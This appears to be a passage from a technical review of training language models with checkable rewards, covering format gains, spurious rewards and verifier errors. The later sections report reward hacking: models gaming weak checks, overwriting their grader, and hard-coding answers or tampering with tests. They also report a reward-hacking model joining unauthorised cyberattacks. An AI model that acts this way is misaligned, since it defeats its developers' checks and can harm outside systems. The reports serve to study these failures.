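The main result covers four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, tested on ARC-Challenge and two broader sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average improvement over 46 comparisons was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the new extractor. The other 18.5 points, or 82% of the reported improvement (95% confidence interval: 77% to 87%), were format gain.

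Training made the models more likely to box their answers. Among responses in which the new extractor found an answer, 29.5% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 66.9% of the trained models'. Three of the four trained models came from Zeng and colleagues, who had used no format reward. The accuracy reward probably taught the models to box their answers because the checker could read boxed answers more reliably. Lyu also cites earlier experiments that raised mathematics scores by rewarding boxed expressions regardless of their content.

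Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format gain only slightly, to 79% of the reported improvement, compared with 86% without the request. Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses, without identifying which model had written each one. When the new extractor found an answer, theirs matched it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers that the extractor had missed, and these were right more often for the trained models. Using their readings lowered the format gain to 77% of the reported improvement, although the sample was too small to show whether this really differs from 82%.

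The result did not hold for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe. Format gain made up only 2.1% of the reported improvement for this pair, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The larger base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained version rarely used a box without being asked. One pair is not enough to tell whether the size, the training recipe or the base model caused the difference.

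The 82% figure also depends heavily on the extractors. On ARC-Challenge, the gain was 30.6 points with box-only extractors. On the same responses, it was 1.0 point with a public extractor that also reads letters in the text, and another that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points. The prompt matters too. In a pilot study with a different prompt, format gain for one pair on MMLU was 31% of the reported improvement, compared with 86% to 88% in the main study. Three pairs built on Qwen models accounted for nearly all of the pooled improvement, and no person read the responses.

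Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the study does not show that 82% of published gains are due to layout. Zeng and colleagues evaluated their models with a script based on code that reads letters in the text, which would reduce the problem. But at least 13 of the 17 published multiple-choice results that Lyu surveyed came from answers extracted from text, so similar errors are possible. Developers can check for them by rescoring their stored responses with a second extractor.

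### Readable reasoning and the language-consistency reward

Correct layout does not make the reasoning readable. R1-Zero learned to use its tags, but its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward for the reasoning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If 90 of 100 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. The researchers trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but its language stayed consistent when the reward was included. Adding the reward left accuracy about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred reasoning they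 could read.

Mistral used a simpler reward, which added 0.1 if the question, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. A language classifier checked this after formulas and code were removed. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. *Magistral* reports that the model then largely kept to the user's language, including languages outside the training set, and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks. *FEVO* instead subtracts 0.5 when neither Chinese nor English makes up a large enough share of the response.

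Without a language reward, a model may settle on the language in which it performs best. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward raised a small model's accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. A model that keeps to the language of the question in common languages may not do so in others. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems in eight languages. The model generally kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese, but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

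A format reward can also preserve the reasoning text without improving the reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the longest series of numbers that rises from left to right when some entries may be skipped. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the series is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. When the reward depended only on the length, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. When a format reward made up 10% of the total, the responses stayed close to their original length. But the model was still poor at identifying the numbers in the series, and simple features of each list predicted the model's answers well, which suggests that it relied on shortcuts.

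These checks also don't measure clarity or style. A dull or muddled response can have the right tags, a boxed answer and consistent English. To make R1's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational style. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. This reward model scored only the final summary that users read.

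## Why checkable rewards work for mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because they largely meet five conditions:

1. A checker can recognise a right answer without knowing how the model found it.
2. The check is cheap enough to run millions of times.
3. A response that passes the check has nearly always succeeded at the task.
4. The model already succeeds sometimes, so training has successes to reinforce.
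5. The check stays reliable while the model learns to pass it.

However, a few models have improved at mathematics even when researchers assigned rewards at random, which suggests that the information in the reward can matter less than the list implies.

### Checking and solving

A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. Every row, column and box must contain each digit once, and how the solver found the numbers doesn't matter. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

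The AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law", proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei looks for five properties in a task: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions. The list overlaps with the five conditions above but leaves out whether the model ever succeeds at the task and whether the check stays reliable during training.

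Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. One of Wei's examples is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Preparation can make an answer easier to check than to produce, even when it otherwise wouldn't be. If someone has stored the correct sum of the two 900-digit numbers, a program only has to compare it with a model's answer. Many competition problems are checked this way, and without the answer key, the checker might have to solve the problem again. For code, a programmer can write a test suite once and run it on any number of programs. Formal proofs need less preparation, because Lean can check a proof without a stored solution.

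Other tasks lack even a precise definition of success. John Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that a central disagreement he has with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, is over Christiano's belief that checking is generally easy. A commenter on the post gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves the buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't easily verify the choice, and nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a computer to solve it, however long it runs.

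A gap can exist even for fiction. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measure it by letting a model choose among its own responses:

gap = average quality of the response the model picks from several − average quality of a single response

Researchers had two small Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the picked stories to single attempts more than half the time, and did so more often as the models chose from more stories. But the ability to pick a better story did not provide a reward that stayed reliable during training. When the researchers trained a model against a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, while the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve.

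### The cost of checking

If each check took one second, a single processor would need about two months to check the 5.3 million responses from R1-Zero's training. A thousand processors working in parallel would need about an hour and a half, because no check depends on another. Human raters can also work in parallel, but each must read the response, and the policy can't be updated until they finish.

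### How much a pass proves

Passing a check is good evidence of correct reasoning only if responses with faulty reasoning rarely pass. Suppose a policy reasons correctly in 20 of 100 responses and always gets the right answer when it does. The other 80 contain faulty reasoning, but some reach the right answer by luck.

| Type of question | Chance that faulty reasoning passes | Rewarded responses out of 100 | Share of rewarded responses with faulty reasoning |
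|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 40 | 50% |
| Ten options | 10% | 28 | 29% |
| Free numerical answer | 1% (assumed) | 20.8 | 4% |

Half of the rewards on the four-option questions would therefore reinforce bad reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the chance of a lucky answer as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for certain options. Adding options makes a random guess less likely to be correct. Well-designed wrong options also help because faulty reasoning leads to them and so receives no reward.

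### A first success to build on

Even a perfect checker can't train a model that never passes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran into this problem with randomly generated arithmetic. One of their answers was 8586.00036544592, and the model so rarely matched numbers like this that training with a reward of 1 or 0 became unstable. They switched to a graded reward:

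reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

The error is the distance from the correct answer, and the relative error is that distance divided by the size of the correct answer. A response of 8586 earns almost 1, while 8500 earns about 0.495. Wrong answers now receive different rewards, which GRPO can compare.

A model's success rate alone does not predict how much it will improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points during its training. Two of these copies each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one copy's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%.

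### Rules and trained reward models

DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding trained reward models on reasoning tasks included reward hacking, the resources needed for retraining, and the complexity these models add to training. Reward hacking and retraining are connected because a reward model learns from a sample of responses, while the policy keeps changing and may start to write responses unlike any in that sample. Developers then have to retrain the reward model to keep its scores meaningful, whereas a program that compares two numbers needs no retraining.

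DeepSeek's later training followed the same reasoning. The final reinforcement learning stage for R1 lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero used only rule-based rewards for all 10,400 steps. The two runs aren't a controlled comparison, because the preference rewards covered general requests for which DeepSeek had no rule.

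Rules cover fewer tasks than trained reward models do. *Sailing by the Stars* (Xiaobao Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes rewards that need no trained model as simpler and usually more stable, but notes that developers can reuse a trained reward model on many kinds of request.

### Random, incorrect and format-only rewards

If these rewards work because they identify right answers, training with a reward that ignores the answer should not improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, several times with GRPO on the same problems, with a different reward rule each time. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

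| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | its answer matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format only | it contains a box with something inside | 13.8 |

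For the incorrect-answer reward, the researchers kept only the problems on which the majority vote was wrong. They also varied the probability of a random reward. Probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1% all produced gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every response received the same reward.

The results mostly did not carry over to other model families. Random, incorrect and format-only rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama 3 models or the OLMo-2 models, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo-2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

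Rewarding correct answers also had a clear advantage on newer problems. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the models' training data ended, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a 2026 revision of the abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

### Training on a single problem

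Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the correct-answer reward but cut the training set to one problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight responses to each copy. Training on one such problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

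Another problem that worked well was to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The base model was already reliable on every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048. The answer key has 12.8, although the root is closer to 12.7. The base model gave 12.7 on 57.8% of its tries and 12.8 on only 6.3%.

Within 100 steps, the model learned to solve the one problem it was trained on almost every time, but its test scores kept rising long afterwards. Late in training, its reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, though its responses to test problems remained readable. Almost every problem the researchers tried training on produced a gain of 30 points or more, except for problems on which the model rarely earned a reward.

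In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute all but 8.6 points of this 37.6-point gain to format correction. In another run, they gave no reward for answers and only encouraged the model to vary its output, which raised the score by 27.4 points. They also report that training on one problem improved a small Llama model. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on a wider range of models, it often failed outside the Qwen family.

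### Why uninformative rewards can raise scores

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, although the code was never run and the model wrote the supposed output itself. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more.

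The researchers then changed the habit directly by making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start each response with a sentence about using Python. This raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When the researchers withheld the format reward from responses that contained Python, it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The correct-answer reward still helped under that restriction, so the model learned something from it besides the use of code.

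The use of code can't explain every case in which uninformative rewards improve a model's performance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two types of reasoning task, although the model almost never used code before or after training.

It is also unclear why random rewards would strengthen any habit, since they push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a batch can change a token's probability. Once the probability rises past its upper limit, clipping allows only downward pushes, and once it falls below its lower limit, only upward ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. If the limit is 20% in either direction, the token's upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can raise this token's probability but never lower it.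 Likely tokens therefore tend to become even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They calculated that the clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal, and they observed gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces fewer wrong responses to reinforce.

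Some of the reported gains may come from understated starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers, including the ones on spurious rewards and one-problem training, and compared their starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported lower starting scores, and some trained models scored below the properly measured starting point. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, makes a rough correction by subtracting about 15 points from every gain. This leaves gains of about 15 points for correct answers, 10 for incorrect answers, 5 for random rewards and none for format. The gain from correct answers would then be three times the gain from random rewards, instead of about a third larger.

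A different prompt can easily change a model's starting score without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments by the same team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

Wu and colleagues blame test contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pre-training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this explanation by hypothesizing that uninformative rewards switch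 the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

To remove the effect of memory, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on their random arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced unstable results with little improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This supports the contamination explanation, but besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with exact decimals, and the correct reward was graded.

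Mao and colleagues got gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. OLMo-2 checkpoints from early in pre-training hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later pre-training checkpoints improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains in some runs only after the model entered mid-training, a stage that uses more selective and task-focused text.

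One experiment separated the effect of the model from the effect of response quality by comparing two copies of a model, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training. Each copy was trained 16 times on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the responses, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. The later copy's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Random updates can therefore produce a large improvement, but identifying the best of the 16 runs requires a test with correct answers.

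The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked for a worked solution to a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

### Which conditions survive

None of these experiments weakens the case for a check that takes little compute and doesn't depend on how the model found its answer. Even training on a single problem used 1,024 checks per step, or about 1.4 million by step 1,400, when the model began to overfit.

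At least in short training runs, a model can improve even when passing the check has little to do with correctness, if it already has a useful habit or mainly needs to learn the answer format. Accurate rewards matter more when the model has to learn more than this. On the random arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to score higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model.

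The results are further evidence that checkable rewards work only when the model already has something to build on. The same reward had very different effects on Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2, and even on two copies of OLMo-2 with the same accuracy, so what a model learned before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward.

The random-reward experiments provide little evidence about whether a check must stay reliable under training. A policy can't learn to increase a random reward, because its responses don't affect it. A checker that accepts a particular kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, since the policy can learn to produce such answers. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can halt its progress or make it collapse.

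## Verifier errors and reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. The verifier's reward is a proxy for the true reward, the one a perfect judge of the intended task would give. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy can be hacked if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

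Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. The two rewards are then:

proxy reward = share of responses accepted

true reward = share of responses accepted × (1 − share of accepted responses that are wrong)

Early in training, the verifier might accept 50% of responses, of which a tenth are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. Later it might accept 70%, of which 40% are wrong, so only 42% of all responses are correct. The proxy reward, which is the share of responses accepted, has risen, while the true reward, which is the share that are correct, has fallen.

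Moya and colleagues show that this process can reinforce itself. Wrong responses that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so updates tend to reinforce them more strongly as they become more common. Learning from correct responses can also increase the number of wrong ones that pass. For example, a policy that learns to write programs that don't crash may produce more correct programs and more plausible wrong ones.

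Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Passing a few tests is good evidence that a program works if its author was trying to write a working program. It is weaker evidence if the program was written by a model trained to pass tests, because that training favours any program that passes, whether or not it works.

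When weak tests accept a program that returns 0 as the largest of several negative numbers, the verifier has made an error. This becomes reward hacking only if training makes such programs more common without also making correct ones more common. Reward hacking does not require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

A badly chosen goal is a separate problem. If a developer asks for the largest number in a list but needs the one farthest from zero, a policy that always returns the largest number completes the task as specified, and better tests of that task would not help. *Checking the Checkers* makes this distinction for written criteria, where a more accurate judge makes fewer errors in applying the criteria but cannot fix ones that specify the wrong goal.

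Researchers can seldom watch the two rewards diverge, because they would train on the true reward if they could easily compute it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute both. Rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter language model explains each decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so software can work out exactly which features mattered.

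The true reward penalised both missing and irrelevant features. The proxy measured only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so naming extra ones did not lower the score. Within 150 training steps, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three had decided the outcome. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871 on average. Training on the proxy did some damage in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied and was clearly distinguishable from chance in only seven.

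### False positives, false negatives and signal strength

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. When the reward is 1 or 0, these rates determine what each kind of response earns on average:

average reward of a correct response = 1 − false negative rate

average reward of a wrong response = false positive rate

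Subtracting the second line from the first gives the signal strength, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts every answer with the same probability.

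Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, applied this to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is J divided by this standard deviation. If half of the policy's responses are correct, the checker in the example gives an average reward of 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.497. The gap is then 0.7 / 0.497, or about 1.41, compared with 1 / 0.5, or 2, for a perfect checker. The errors therefore remove about 30% of the push towards correct answers.

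In a simplified model of training, Rad and colleagues derive how fast the share of wrong responses changes:

rate of change = −(learning rate) × (J / standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here p is the current share of wrong responses. Every other quantity in the formula is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, wrong responses become rarer. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. The researchers found the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial verifier errors.

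The simplified model also predicts that training eventually reaches the same final accuracy for any J above zero, and that errors affect only how long this takes. Real training runs end before reaching that accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, but at a J of 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. At the same J, accepting wrong programs was therefore somewhat more harmful than rejecting right ones.

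### Measured error rates

Mathematics checkers rarely accept wrong answers but reject many correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems from four training sets, using GPT-4o to label the answers as correct or incorrect. Its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. If half of all answers are correct, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.9% and a J of about 0.85.

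The checkers did worse on harder material. They recognised 78% of correct answers in the most difficult of the four sets, and Hugging Face's checker recognised 47% in a set of general science questions. The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare by rule. A checker that works well at the start of a project may therefore need replacing as models improve.

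In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a common rule-based checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to check them again. Both models judged 38.5% of these responses correct, and a manual review of 200 of them found one mistake. Because this figure is a share of rejected answers, it does not measure how often the checker rejects correct ones. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in either the response or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

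These rejections waste training problems. Early in one training run, the checker marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. In the 15% of problems where only the checker rejected every response, there was a correct answer to reinforce, but the model being trained learned nothing from it under GRPO because all the rewards were 0.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In an audit by Xin, summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

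Test suites for code tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. An automated attacker found wrong fixes that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Another experiment used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, because programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

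### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

Training can work despite many random errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving wrong answers 1 and correct answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. Part of the rise from such a low starting score may come from learning the answer format.

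Other models are more sensitive to reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although the simplified model predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4). El Mansouri and colleagues, also cited in *Checking the Checkers*, found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the setting. They trained without clipping, and a short test suggested that restoring it would recover some of the loss.

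Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage, because the policy can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and added one kind of error at a time. They trained a separate copy of each model against each faulty checker, then measured true accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
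|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
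| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two word-based errors look almost identical, but rewarding "Certainly" left the models well above their starting accuracy, while rewarding "python" ruined it. Training reinforced the way of answering that came with each word, rather than just adding the word to the models' usual answers. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote code that nobody ran and made up its output, so the final answer was usually wrong.

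Egashira and colleagues found that they could largely predict the outcome from how often the rewarded pattern appears before training and whether responses containing it are better or worse than average. They tested this with three-word phrases. "To the result" and "reason step by" each appeared in about 12% of responses before training. "To the result" tended to occur in correct working, and rewarding it left accuracy at about 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which tended to occur in worse responses, left accuracy at about 2%, with the model repeating its instructions instead of answering.

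A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one on either side, training stalled at a mediocre level. The researchers then halved the range to cover only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final models were worse, probably because training pushed them consistently in one direction.

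False negatives that followed a pattern were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them and still had to answer correctly. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

The main pattern also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the errors in these experiments were artificial, and the task was simple enough for the researchers to know the true accuracy throughout. Real verifiers may combine several kinds of error, and their flaws may be harder for a policy to find. Even in the arithmetic task, the policy stopped exploiting "python" when the checker rewarded it only half the time.

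### Loopholes in real training tasks

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a loophole in puzzles that ask a model to infer a general rule. Each puzzle describes a set of trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. For example, if a train with a red car goes east and a train with a blue car goes west, a suitable rule is that any train with a red car goes east. A simple verifier applies the model's rule to the listed trains and checks whether it predicts every label correctly.

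A model can pass this check by listing which trains go east instead of finding a rule. The researchers detected such lists by renaming every train and car while keeping the colours and other properties the same, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which are trained with RLVR, sometimes took the shortcut of giving lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which the researchers classed as trained without it, never did. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

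These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same base model, changing only the verifier. With the simple verifier, a growing gap opened between the reward and the score under changed names. With a verifier that changed the names before checking, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the simple verifier caused the behaviour, at least in this family of puzzles.

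Some of the lists were written to look like rules. The researchers suggest that training may have pushed the models to hide what they were doing. A simpler possible explanation is that the task asked for an answer in the form of a rule.

A weak check does not always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. One group of training runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a different set with about 105 per exercise. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and methods of analysis before collecting the data.

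After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new exercises, and the study ruled out a lead of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model's progress. Zhang also examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger set of tests and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them.

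False positives did not increase during training, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The largest group of errors contained 55 wrong programs, all different. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where the damage came from a single habit that earned rewards on every problem. A program that happens to pass the weak tests for one exercise does little to help with the next. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but the study cannot show what would happen with larger models or much longer training.

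The risk is greater when the policy can change the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model could overwrite the program that graded its code. Its early attempts to do this failed, and it returned to solving the problems. It later succeeded, and ended up tampering in 99.9% of its responses and solving only 1.2% of the problems. Models turned to tampering most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

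Models can also learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues, cited in the same review, fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without such examples, two learned to hack.

These problems also occur in models that people use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often write expected answers directly into their code or interfere with the tests, sometimes after being told not to. It cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the 13 leading models Thaman tested exploited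 the grader in 0% to 22.3% of attempts, depending on the model.

### Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking

Learning to exploit rewards may change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in coding environments used to train its commercial models. The reward-hacking models then misbehaved in unrelated situations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that training did not directly reward.

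Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found some emergent misalignment in experiments outside a company's production training. They released their code and some of the trained models, so other researchers can test the result.

In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a version of the company's Opus model to hack rewards. They then placed it in simulations of recent incidents in which AI models had attacked computer systems without permission. The model joined the attacks in every simulation, and in one case it attacked Hugging Face to get an answer key. A version without the reward hacking training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

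This comparison suggests that the training caused the attacks, but it involved one model that the researchers had set out to corrupt. It does not show how often ordinary training has the same effect. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents.

They also found that standard tests of the model's behaviour gave little sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic had a similar problem with its released models, and conceded in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

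Some verifier errors may not carry this risk. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP study looked like honest attempts, unlike the obvious cheating in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Training on them might therefore be less likely to teach a general willingness to cheat, but the study did not test this.

### Remedies

Stricter tests can close known loopholes, but they do not always produce a better model. In Zhang's experiment, the larger set of tests removed the inflated reward but hardly improved the model's programming. For agents that use tools, *Checking the Checkers* reports that Thaman cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by strengthening the graders, without reducing task success.

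Tests added to repair weak suites need checking too. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for this purpose rejected the known correct fix, so adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

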